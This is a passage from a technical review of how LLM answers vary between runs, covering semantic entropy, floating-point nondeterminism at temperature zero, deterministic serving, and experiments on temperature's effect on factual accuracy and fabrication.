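3. Work out each cluster's share of the answers, p, and compute the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the clusters.

The entropy is 0 if every answer has the same meaning. With five answers, it can be at most ln 5, or about 1.61. The unit is the nat because the entropy is calculated with the natural logarithm.

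Suppose a model describes someone's birthplace in five runs as "born in Leeds", "Leeds-born", "a native of Leeds", "born in Bradford" and "born in Leeds". The table shows the entropy under correct and incorrect groupings.

| Grouping | Shares | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| By exact string | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.33 |
| By meaning | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 |
| By meaning, with "a native of Leeds" wrongly separate | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.95 |
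| By meaning, with Bradford wrongly merged into Leeds | 1.0 | 0 |

Counting strings makes the model look almost as uncertain as it could be with five runs. Counting meanings leaves only the disagreement between Leeds and Bradford, which gives an entropy of −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. With so few runs, a single clustering error can change the result greatly. In the last two rows, one wrong split nearly doubles the entropy, and wrongly merging Leeds with Bradford reduces it to zero.

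The full version of the method weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. Many commercial services don't provide those probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also define a discrete version that counts answers, as in the table. The discrete version performed about as well. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy computed from the exact wording. This statistic is called the AUROC, and chance would give 50%.

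Farquhar and colleagues also report a case where the method failed. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and answered "1998" in one run and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate clusters and reported uncertainty, even though the shorter answer had only left out the day and month.

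For biographies, the team used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and they don't contradict each other. This rule matches the two BSkyB dates, but the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. If "1951" comes first, "March 1951" and "June 1951" can both join its cluster, although they contradict each other. If "March 1951" comes first, "June 1951" must start a new cluster.

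The biography method first splits a text into claims. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer, and the original model answers each question three more times. The program then averages the entropy of the answers over the six questions. Regenerating whole sentences had not worked, because one run might describe a person's family and another their career. If more than half of the new answers contain words such as "unknown" or "not available", the method sets the entropy to its maximum. A model that consistently declines to give a date therefore gets the same score as one that gives a different date every time.

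Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers disagree in meaning, so a false answer that never varies scores 0. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions.

### Corrections and cheaper versions

A small sample usually misses some of the rarer meanings, so the discrete version tends to be too low. McCabe and colleagues confirmed this by comparing estimates from 10 answers with those from 100. They borrowed a correction from ecology, where researchers use the number of species a survey found only once to estimate how many it missed.

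In the Leeds example, one meaning, Bradford, occurs only once among the five answers, so the estimated coverage of the sample is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. With two meanings observed, the estimated true total is about 2.5. The standard ecological formula multiplies each cluster's share by the coverage, then gives more weight to rare clusters because a sample of five could easily have missed them. This raises the entropy from 0.50 to 0.79.

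McCabe and colleagues' version, which also uses entailment scores to estimate the number of meanings, had the smallest average error in all 20 combinations of models and question sets. Clustering errors can have the opposite effect to missing meanings, because wrongly separated paraphrases raise the entropy. Correcting only for missing meanings could then make the estimate worse.

Another variant, kernel language entropy, replaces all-or-nothing clusters with graded links between answers. In McCabe and colleagues' implementation, a model compares each pair of answers in both directions, and each direction adds 1 to the link for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. "1998" and "1 October 1998" would get 1.5 out of 2 if the model labels them correctly, so a missing day no longer counts as much as a wrong year.

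Hoche and colleagues kept the semantic entropy formula but changed how answers are compared. They trained an embedding model to place correct answers to a question close together and wrong ones further away, with the question included in the input. The model processes each answer once, while an entailment model has to process pairs, so the comparison time fell from more than a second per question to about 0.03 seconds. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726, averaged over questions about texts and images. Part of that gain may reflect a weak baseline, since it used a specialised entailment model and Farquhar and colleagues had preferred GPT-3.5 for short answers. The training also never compares two different wrong answers with each other, which a study of contradictions needs to do.

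### When the measure decides the conclusion

The same runs can look stable or unstable depending on the measure. Giordano and Razniewski compared repeated runs about Babylon and got 0.33 by exact Jaccard similarity, 58.3% by matches above the embedding threshold and 0.89 by average embedding similarity. Lists about unrelated subjects scored 0.44 by average embedding similarity, so 0.89 shows less agreement than it would if unrelated lists scored zero.

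A measure of wording can also fail to show whether facts changed. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated prompts to GPT-4o-mini and found that the average word overlap between runs fell from 0.89 at T = 0 to 0.52 at T = 0.7. The prompts included requests for a haiku and for gardening advice, and Nicholson notes that harmless paraphrasing lowers the score, so the drop can't show whether any fact changed.

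Hua and colleagues found that the scoring method could create most of the apparent difference in accuracy between prompts. They gave the model Gemma-2 science exam questions with 12 different prompts, using greedy decoding throughout. When they scored the probabilities the model gave the listed options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When an AI judge scored the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

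People checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of these questions, and for 14% of the questions, at least one prompt changed whether the answer was right. Average accuracy stayed stable because gains and losses largely cancelled out, as they can when the temperature changes.

The choice of measure matters less when answers are short. In *Anchor and Check*, replacing exact match with entailment on two sets of trivia questions changed no overall comparison between methods by more than 0.4 points. A one-word answer leaves little room for paraphrase, while a model writing a biography can reorder and reword the same facts on every run.

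## Identical requests with sampling switched off

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so two runs of the same request at T = 0 should produce identical text. But hosted services often return different texts, so a researcher who compares T = 0 with T = 0.7 may see differences that the temperature did not cause.

### How a greedy answer can change

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three decimal digits of precision. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total.

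Suppose a format keeps three significant digits and the numbers to add are 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds back to 1000. The same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1000. Adding in pairs gives 1000 for the first pair and 8 for the second. Their sum, 1008, rounds to 1010.

The order depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server groups active requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them at once. New requests join and finished ones leave between tokens, so the batch size keeps changing. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a chip that has two processors. If the batch has one row of four numbers to add, the program splits the row between the processors, and each adds a pair. If there are four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds them from left to right. With the numbers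 above, the same row would total 1010 in the small batch and 1000 in the large one.

A model's logits come from a long series of floating-point sums, so a different batch size can change the logits' last digits. The same token usually still has the highest logit. But if the top two tokens are nearly tied, the change can reverse their order. Greedy decoding then picks the other token, and the rest of the answer may change with it.

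Horace He gave this account in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He argues against the simpler explanation that results vary because a graphics chip's many parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results in that order. He points out that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip gives exactly the same result every time, even though the cores work in parallel. Some operations do add results in order of arrival, but a language model normally uses none of them when it generates text. However, He got different results for the same row of a matrix when he multiplied it alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows.

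A server that received exactly the same set of requests would therefore return the same answers. But each user controls only one request in the batch, so the variation looks random to them. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because a seed controls random draws and greedy decoding makes none. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, note that a seed usually cannot remove this variation in hosted services.

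Batch size is the main cause in He's account, but servers also vary in whether they process a long prompt in one piece or several, and whether they reuse saved calculations from an earlier request that began with the same words. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested both with Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM's default settings. The logits matched exactly in 49 of 90 comparisons between ways of dividing the prompt, and in 3 of 14 comparisons between saved and fresh calculations. Logits that differ only in the last digit can still produce the same tokens.

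### One prompt, 1,000 runs

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct texts. The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two answers chosen at random would differ somewhere at least 92% of the time.

All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

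Both versions in this first split are true, because Queens is a borough of New York City. The shorter one leaves out the borough, so the two differ slightly in content as well as wording.

The eight New York City answers account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts. At least 72 texts therefore agree on Queens and differ only later, at points the article does not describe. Some of those differences could involve a date or a prize, so the experiment does not show whether any fact about Feynman changed.

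When the researchers replaced the usual calculations with ones that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The model, prompt and temperature had not changed, so this is strong evidence for He's explanation.

### Which tokens can flip

The rounding differences matter only where more than one token has a substantial probability. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran exam questions 50 times each on four models and four kinds of chip, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at every step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, while about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large variations were in tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9.

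Softmax explains the pattern because it turns the same shift in logits into different changes in probability, and the logits varied by similar amounts everywhere. With two candidates, raising one logit by 0.1 moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.991. Variation was similar across model sizes and chips. Fu and colleagues infer that some models' answers vary more because those models are undecided more often or write longer answers.

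Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, counted the flips by running Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on the same texts both one at a time and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. In all 62 cases, the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. When they ran the texts one at a time again, nothing changed, which again fits He's account.

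The number format had a large effect. In a separate comparison on one chip, there were 320 flips in bfloat16, 45 in float16 (which keeps about one more decimal digit), and none in a 32-bit format. Variation grew with batch size in Fu and colleagues' tests but stayed almost constant in this study.

Even a small chance of a flip at each token can change many answers. In a version of the model trained on school mathematics and run in bfloat16, 197 of about 30,000 tokens flipped, or 0.65%. Answers averaged 119 tokens, and at that length a 0.65% risk per token gives about a 54% chance of at least one flip. When measured, 53.8% of answers differed by at least one token, but this doesn't show how often the final number changed.

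The gap between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so these measurements can be compared with the two facts from the earlier calculations. The well-known fact, with a probability of 0.90 on the right answer and 0.06 on the next, has a gap of 2.7. The mathematics model never flipped at a gap above 0.5, so rounding would not change this answer. The uncertain fact, with 0.40 on a wrong answer and 0.35 on the right one, has a gap of 0.13. Half of the flips happened at gaps of about that size or more, so a birthplace that is only slightly more probable than the next candidate could change between runs at T = 0.

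### How much services vary

The amount of variation differs between services. Nicholson sent the same prompts 20 or 30 times at T = 0 and divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs. A model that never varied would score 0.03 to 0.05. The hosted GPT-4o-mini scored 0.24, or about five to seven distinct texts per prompt, and a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.09, or two or three. At T = 0.7, both models scored 0.99, so nearly every run produced a new text.

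The local model handled one request at a time, so changing batch sizes can't explain its variation. Reusing saved calculations might, but Nicholson did not test for that. Replacing words in the prompt with synonyms had a larger effect than repeating the same prompt. At T = 0, the synonyms raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.24 to 0.57.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, express the variation as a temperature. They asked hosted models the same questions 100 times each at T = 0 and measured how often the most common text appeared. They then ran two small local models at known temperatures and looked for the temperature that gave the most similar results. These were the averages of the two estimates:

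| Hosted model at T = 0 | Equivalent temperature |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.075 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.065 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 |

The values are rough. For GPT-4.1 nano, one local model gave 0.05 and the other 0.10. Answers were limited to 32 tokens, which left few chances for flips, and the other three models received only 30 questions. Claude Sonnet 4's value of zero means that its short answers to those 30 questions never changed.

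At a true temperature of 0.075, the correct answer to the uncertain fact would appear in about 14% of runs instead of none. The answer to the well-known fact would almost never change. The comparison is imperfect because sampling can occasionally pick a token much less likely than the top one, whereas rounding can change the choice only when the top tokens are nearly tied.

### Whether the answers change too

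Responses that differ in wording may still give the same answer. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, measured variation in both wording and answers. They gave five hosted models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at T = 0 and with a fixed seed. On some sets, a model's accuracy was 5 to 15 percentage points higher in its best run than in its worst.

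The table shows the results for GPT-4o on six of the sets when the prompt included a few worked examples. Each figure is a percentage of the questions.

| Questions | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten | Right in all ten | Right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 0.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 | 88.0 |
| Professional accounting | 4.6 | 66.7 | 57.8 | 89.0 |
| European history | 9.1 | 81.2 | 72.1 | 89.1 |
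| Public relations | 37.3 | 92.7 | 73.6 | 80.0 |
| Jokes on band and film names | 0.0 | 95.2 | 88.4 | 93.2 |
| Logical deduction | 36.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

Most of the variation was in wording. On the joke questions, the text was never identical across all ten runs, but the chosen option was the same every time for 95% of questions. Some answers also changed. GPT-4o was right in at least one run and wrong in at least one other on 17% of the European history questions and 44% of the college mathematics questions.

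Part of this may come from the measurement, because a program with many hard-coded rules extracted the chosen option from each answer and could have counted an unusual format as a changed answer. The mathematics and accounting questions also require calculation, where one changed token can make the later steps wrong. Models tended to be less stable when they wrote longer answers, as we would expect if every token had a small chance of changing. European history questions are probably closer to looking up a fact, and the answers to about one in five of them changed at least once in ten runs.

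Atil and colleagues could not inspect the hosted services, but when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own chips without the usual speed optimisations, the results were deterministic. This suggests that the serving software causes the variation. The hosted models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

### Rerun variation as the baseline

A researcher comparing two settings should also compare identical runs at one setting. Suppose a researcher asks for 100 birth years once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7, and 12 of the years differ. If two runs at temperature 0 differ on nine years, temperature accounts for at most a small part of the 12, and the remaining three could be chance. If the two runs at temperature 0 agree on every year, temperature is the obvious explanation for all 12 differences.

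Rerun variation is the difference between two runs of an identical request at identical settings. A changed setting has a measurable effect only if it produces more variation than that. The baseline must use the same measure as the comparison. Nicholson's rise from 0.24 to 0.99 shows clearly that temperature changes wording more than a rerun does, but the same prompts might have a very different baseline for facts. The researcher also needs several runs at T = 0.7 to tell whether the higher temperature shifts the answers towards a different year or only spreads them over more years.

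Two runs are too few to estimate the baseline well. Atil and colleagues repeated the college mathematics questions 20 times with two models and found that the accuracy scores were not normally distributed. They recommend reporting the lowest and highest scores, because an average with a standard deviation would describe the results poorly.

A short pilot test can also miss the variation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed nothing with 512-token texts, but with 256-token texts it altered the gap between the top two logits at more than half of the steps. A baseline should therefore use the same prompts as the experiment. Alternating the settings also makes more sense than running all the T = 0 requests first, because traffic on a hosted service changes through the day.

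### The cost of deterministic serving

Someone who runs a model on their own servers can remove much of this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order for every batch size. This is slower because the software can no longer use the fastest method for each size. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

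LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic mode slows SGLang, another program for running models on servers, by an average of 34%. In 50 trials of one test, the normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, so a researcher can repeat a run exactly at temperatures above zero. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

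The slowdown can be much greater for large models. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's deterministic mode cut the amount of text produced per second by up to 74%. In one example, the time to compute the next token for 32 requests rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds, while their own system, CoRun, took 32.6 milliseconds. CoRun processes each prompt alone, then fills every batch with dummy entries up to a fixed size, so the faster calculations always use the same order. The dummy entries waste computation when few requests are active, and with only one request CoRun can be slower than vLLM's mode.

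The slowdown can also affect users who don't need identical answers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests in which only one required determinism. The whole batch had to use the slower calculations, and its output fell by 56%. That may be why few services offer deterministic answers to the public.

Other remedies also have drawbacks. The 32-bit format gave no flips in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test, but it needs about twice the memory and computation. The researchers also trained the mathematics model to separate its top two candidates more clearly. The share of answers that differed fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%.

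Deterministic modes don't yet work for every model. Qin and colleagues found that vLLM's deterministic mode gave identical logits in all their tests of Llama 3.1 8B, but the deterministic modes of both vLLM and SGLang gave mismatches with Gemma 3 4B. Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it was slower than the normal modes. Vosti guarantees identical results only when the model and setup stay the same, so a different chip or software version can still change the answer.

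## Experiments on questions with known answers

Most controlled experiments on decoding settings use questions with one correct answer, because researchers can then measure accuracy directly and compare settings over thousands of answers. Some experiments require the model to rely on its training or reason its way to the answer, while others give it documents that contain the answer.

### Multiple-choice exams from T = 0 to T = 1

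Renze and Guven ran the best-known early experiment in 2024, on models that newer ones have since surpassed. They drew multiple-choice questions from ten tests in subjects such as science, medicine, law and mathematics. Nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, reasoned step by step before choosing an answer. Every model answered 100 questions ten times each at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1.0, and GPT-3.5 was also tested on a 1,000-question exam.

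Most models became slightly less accurate as the temperature rose, but none of the changes was statistically significant. For GPT-3.5 on the longer exam, the p-value was 0.403, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least that large about 40% of the time. Renze and Guven tested higher temperatures only with GPT-3.5. Its accuracy dropped quickly above 1.0 and reached zero at about 1.6, by which point the text was incoherent.

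Renze and Guven found significant differences between temperatures in two of the ten subject tests, so they looked at the individual problems. At T = 0, GPT-3.5 tended to get a problem right every time or never. From T = 0.1 upwards, its results on the same problem were mixed, but the average over all problems stayed about the same. This fits the arithmetic for uncertain answers, where gains on some questions offset losses on others.

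The experiment could have missed a small effect. Its statistical test treated the 11 temperatures as if each had a separate set of questions, but all 11 used the same set. With separate sets and no effect, the test statistic would average about 10, but for seven of the nine models it was below 4. A test that compared answers to the same question across temperatures would have been more sensitive. Most of the questions also called for reasoning rather than recall, and the multiple-choice format excluded most of the wrong names and dates that a model might otherwise give.

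### Trivia answers from T = 0.2 to T = 2

Fastowski and colleagues asked for short written answers instead. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families on three sets of general-knowledge questions, with no documents to consult. For each model and question set, they found 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at a temperature of 0. They then asked the model each of these questions ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2.

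Accuracy fell as the temperature rose for every model on every question set. The two Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and the larger Qwen model lost less.

To compare individual facts, the researchers define a breaking temperature, t_b. This is the lowest tested temperature at which fewer than half of the ten runs give the correct answer. They combine it with the model's initial uncertainty, H, in a Factual Robustness Score (FRS):

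f = (1 − H)^d × (t_b + 1) − H / (t_b + 1)

FRS = (f + 1) / (f + 2)

H is the entropy of the ten most likely tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer and scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means all ten are equally likely. The exponent d, which is at least 1, controls how heavily uncertainty counts against a fact. The second line converts the result to a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose that H is 0.1 and d is 1. If the answer breaks at a temperature of 1.4, f is 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.1/2.4, or 2.12, and the score is 3.12/4.12, or 0.76. If it breaks at 0.6, the score is 0.70. The scores are close, although many people use a temperature of 0.6 and few use 1.4. An answer that does not break at any temperature up to 2.0 automatically scores 1.

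The formula gives at most 0.8 to any answer that breaks, so a model's average score sets a minimum on the share of its answers that never broke. The larger Qwen model averaged 0.935 with d = 1, so at least two-thirds of its answers never broke. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.923, which puts its share at 61% or more. Most of these two models' correct answers were therefore still right in at least half of the runs at T = 2.0. The smaller Llama model averaged only 0.761, so all of its answers may have broken.

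Some kinds of facts were more robust than others. Fastowski and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring questions for each model and sorted them by type. Up to 73% of the questions with numerical answers were in the high-scoring group, compared with up to 65% of those about places. Questions about people's names did worst in every model. The researchers suggest that a year takes fewer tokens than a name, leaving fewer chances for error.

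### Why the two results differ

Renze and Guven found that accuracy falls above T = 1, as did Fastowski and colleagues. Fastowski and colleagues nevertheless say their result contradicts Renze and Guven's, which they describe as finding no effect from 0 to 1.6. Renze and Guven reported no significant effect only for temperatures up to 1.0, and GPT-3.5's accuracy in their study was zero by 1.6.

Below T = 1, the choice of questions accounts for at least part of the difference. Fastowski and colleagues started from questions with 100% accuracy at T = 0, so accuracy could only stay the same or fall. If a model answers 100 questions like the one in the earlier calculations, with well-calibrated probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for its three candidate answers, greedy decoding gets 40 right. At T = 1, accuracy falls from 100% to 40% if a researcher keeps only those 40 questions, but from 40%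 to 34.5% if they keep all 100, because sampling sometimes finds the right answer to the other 60.

Fastowski and colleagues chose this design to measure how stable a model's correct answers are. The design suits that purpose, but it can't show whether T = 0 or T = 1 gives more true answers overall.

The five-token limit on answers may have added to the drop. The prompts included two examples of brief answers, but a run that began "He was born in the" would use up its five tokens before reaching the country and count as wrong. If such openings become more common at higher temperatures, some answers will be marked wrong only because of their wording. But a five-token answer also gives a model few chances to sample a bad token, so longer answers could fail at lower temperatures than these did.

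*PROOF* (2026) comes closer to a general test of recall. It tested 18 open-weight models on factual questions that included an "I don't know" option, then repeated the test on a fixed 10% of the questions with different decoding settings. Changing the settings changed accuracy by up to 15.7 percentage points. This is much more than Renze and Guven's results would suggest, but it is the largest change among the 18 models, the weakest of which scored below chance. Rewording the questions neutrally changed accuracy by up to 26.5 points.

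### The same question ten times

A model's average accuracy can stay stable even if its answer to the same question changes from one attempt to the next. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured both accuracy and consistency. They asked 26 models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge or medicine, repeating each question ten times at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). They counted a question as consistent if at least nine of the ten answers were the same.

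The table gives general-knowledge results for four models, as percentages. "Consistently wrong" is the share of all questions on which the model kept giving a false answer.

| Model | Accuracy, T = 0.3 | Accuracy, T = 1.0 | Consistent, T = 0.3 | Consistent, T = 1.0 | Consistently wrong, T = 0.3 | Consistently wrong, T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 59.0 | 42.8 | 53 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
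| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 64.5 | 61.6 | 79 | 50 | 22 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5 | 80.5 | 98 | 94 | 18 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruct | 82.6 | 82.3 | 96 | 87 | 15 | 10 |

The instruct version of Llama 3 8B lost only about three points of accuracy between T = 0.3 and T = 1.0, but the share of questions it answered consistently fell from 79% to 50%. Accuracy alone therefore understates the effect of temperature. When someone fills in a profile from a single run, temperature affects how many of the entries would change if the run were repeated.

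The most frequent of the ten answers was right on about 65% of questions at T = 0.3 and 64% at T = 1.0, counting ties as right. The higher temperature mostly made the individual answers vary more, without changing which one was most frequent.

Raising the temperature also made errors easier to detect. At T = 0.3, the instruct model gave the same wrong answer almost every time on 22% of the questions, so repeating those questions would not have revealed the errors. At T = 1.0, this happened on only 7%. As a result, 86% of consistent answers were right at T = 1.0, compared with 73% at T = 0.3. On the medical questions, however, consistent answers from several weak models became less reliable as the temperature rose.

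The base version of Llama 3 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, lost 16 points of accuracy. Three IBM Granite base models also lost more than 10 points. This fits the earlier finding that instruction training concentrates probability on fewer tokens. The accuracy of the two largest models in the table hardly changed, though Pinhanez and colleagues warn that the training data of large models may have included the test questions.

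### Where accuracy does fall

Larger models also perform well at higher temperatures than smaller ones do. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open-weight models at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, with top-p at 0.9. The tasks covered six abilities, including causal reasoning, translation and summarization, but not recall of facts.

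Li and colleagues use "mutation temperature" for the point where a model's performance on a task drops sharply. For instruction following, it was between 1.0 and 1.3 for models with 1 to 4 billion weights, between 1.3 and 1.6 for those with 6 to 13 billion, and between 1.6 and 1.9 for those with 40 to 80 billion. Instruction following hardly changed below T = 1. Medium and large models improved slightly on causal reasoning at T = 1.3. GPT-3.5 graded the answers for both abilities, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its grades are hard to verify without checking every case by hand.

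Accuracy can drop because the model fails to produce a usable answer, even if it doesn't choose a different one. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* compared the runs that still ended in a readable answer at T = 1.3 with greedy decoding on the same multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 scored 78.9% under both settings, and OLMo-3 scored 73.3% under both. Llama 3.1's large overall loss therefore came mainly from runs without a usable answer. For other models, the completed answers were also less accurate, by 4 points for Llama 3 8B, 16 for Hermes-3 and 21 for Mistral 7B.

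Accuracy can also fall considerably between temperatures of 0 and 1 when a task requires long, exact output. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), the model Phi-4 had to write out nested expressions as text and then recover the originals. Its success rate fell from 35.7% at T = 0 to 30.7% at T = 0.4 and 13.9% at T = 1.0. The rate fell most for deeply nested expressions and stayed between 53% and 63% for simple ones. A complete list of a company's subsidiaries in a fixed format may be more like a nested expression, while a birth date is closer to a simple one.

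### Answers from supplied documents

Many factual tools give the model documents and ask it to answer from them. The documents should make the right answer much more probable, so temperature should matter less. The smaller tests support this for most models.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 questions about the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles and made versions of the articles with invented names, dates and numbers. Two models answered questions about the real and altered articles at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. On the real articles, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score fell from 69.7% at T = 0 to 68.8% at T = 1.0, and Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 91.7% to 91.0%. All scores changed by less than 1.2 points across temperatures, and each had a margin of error of about two points.

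Both models scored about three points higher on the real articles than on the invented ones, probably because they had learned something about the subjects in training. That advantage was nearly the same at every temperature, so sampling doesn't seem to have changed how much the models relied on memory.

In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026) tested four older models on health questions with supporting text. A program turned each answer into a set of simple facts and scored its similarity to a reference answer from 0 to 1. Between temperatures of 0 and 1.0, the scores of Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral changed by less than 0.02. Falcon-7B's score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on consumer health questions and from 0.45 to 0.39 on research questions.

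The other three models were chat or instruction-trained versions, and the researchers included Falcon-7B only as a baseline, so its drop resembles those of the base models in the repetition trials. The stability of the other three is weaker evidence than it looks because the score relies partly on embeddings, which can overlook a changed number.

### A test of 35 models

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest experiment on supplied documents. Roig, who developed the test, works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor. A program uses templates to turn a database of invented facts into documents and questions, so every question has a known answer that no model could have learned in training. Scoring is automatic, without an AI judge.

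Some questions ask for a fact in one document, and others require the model to combine several documents, for example by counting or adding. A third group has no answer in the documents, because the questions ask about someone or something that never appears or about a detail that a document leaves out. A specific answer to one of these questions is a fabrication, and the fabrication rate is the share of these questions that the model gets wrong.

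The experiment tested 35 open-weight models with about 32,000 tokens of documents. It also tested 26 of them with 128,000 tokens and 11 with 200,000. Each model answered every question eight times at each temperature (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0), and some ran on more than one type of chip. In total, there were 90 configurations, each a combination of model, document length and hardware.

Temperature usually made little difference to overall accuracy. With 32,000 tokens, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about two points, compared with more than 70 points between the best and worst models. A few models were more sensitive, such as Llama 3.1 405B, whose accuracy varied by 7.9 points. Accuracy also varied more on questions that combined documents, by up to 11.9 points for one model.

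Most of these differences seem to be larger than the variation between chips. For six models, Roig compares the range of scores over the four temperatures with the difference between two types of chip at T = 0. The range was 1.3 to 9.4 times as large. Noise alone would explain some of this, because the range of four noisy scores averages about 1.8 times the gap between two. The lowest ratio, 1.3 for Qwen3 235B, is therefore no evidence of a temperature effect, but the other five were all at least 3.3.

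### Whether T = 0 increases fabrication

For each configuration, Roig recorded whether T = 0 or one of the higher temperatures gave the best result. For fabrication, the best result is the lowest rate.

| Measure | T = 0 best | A higher temperature best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Facts in one document | 42 | 48 |
| Combining documents | 51 | 39 |
| Fabrication | 42 | 48 |

T = 0 had the lowest fabrication in 42 of the 90 configurations. If temperature had no effect and all four scores varied equally by chance, it would have the lowest in about a quarter of them, or 22 or 23. Roig concludes from the last row that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models and that setting T = 0 can increase it, but that row compares T = 0 with three higher temperatures together.

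That isn't good evidence that T = 0 reduces fabrication either. The eight passes at T = 0 mostly repeat the same answers, so a lucky or unlucky set of answers stays in the average. At higher temperatures, some of the luck cancels out. The T = 0 score therefore varies more, which makes it come first more often and also last more often. If the other three settings always scored the same, T = 0 would come first half the time without being any better. Its 47% for fabrication is compatible with no effect, and its 60% for overall accuracy is only modestly above what chance could produce. A count of how often T = 0 came last would help settle this, but Roig's tally covers only the best setting.

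For documents of 32,000 tokens, Roig lists each model's fabrication rate at its most accurate setting and its lowest rate at any temperature. The two rates are within one percentage point of each other for 28 of the 35 models. The largest gap is for Llama 3.1 70B, which fabricated answers to 53.0% of the unanswerable questions at its most accurate setting and 49.5% at the temperature where it fabricated least. Results for Qwen3 235B at T = 0 differed by 2.4 points between two servers with the same type of chip, so many of these small gaps could be variation between runs.

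The choice of model and the length of the documents affected fabrication rates far more than temperature did. With 32,000 tokens, the lowest rate for any model was 1.2%, and the median was about 25%. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% with 32,000 tokens to about 70% with 200,000. Roig tested only open-weight models and English documents, and notes that nobody has replicated the findings with a different test.

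### Endless repetition

Roig's evidence against T = 0 is much stronger for a different failure, in which a model starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches the length limit. Greedy decoding makes this worse because once a repeated phrase becomes the most probable continuation, the model always chooses it. With sampling, the model may draw a different token and stop repeating itself.

Roig counted an answer as a loop if it reached the length limit. The table shows the percentage of such answers for five of the ten cases with the most significant effects.

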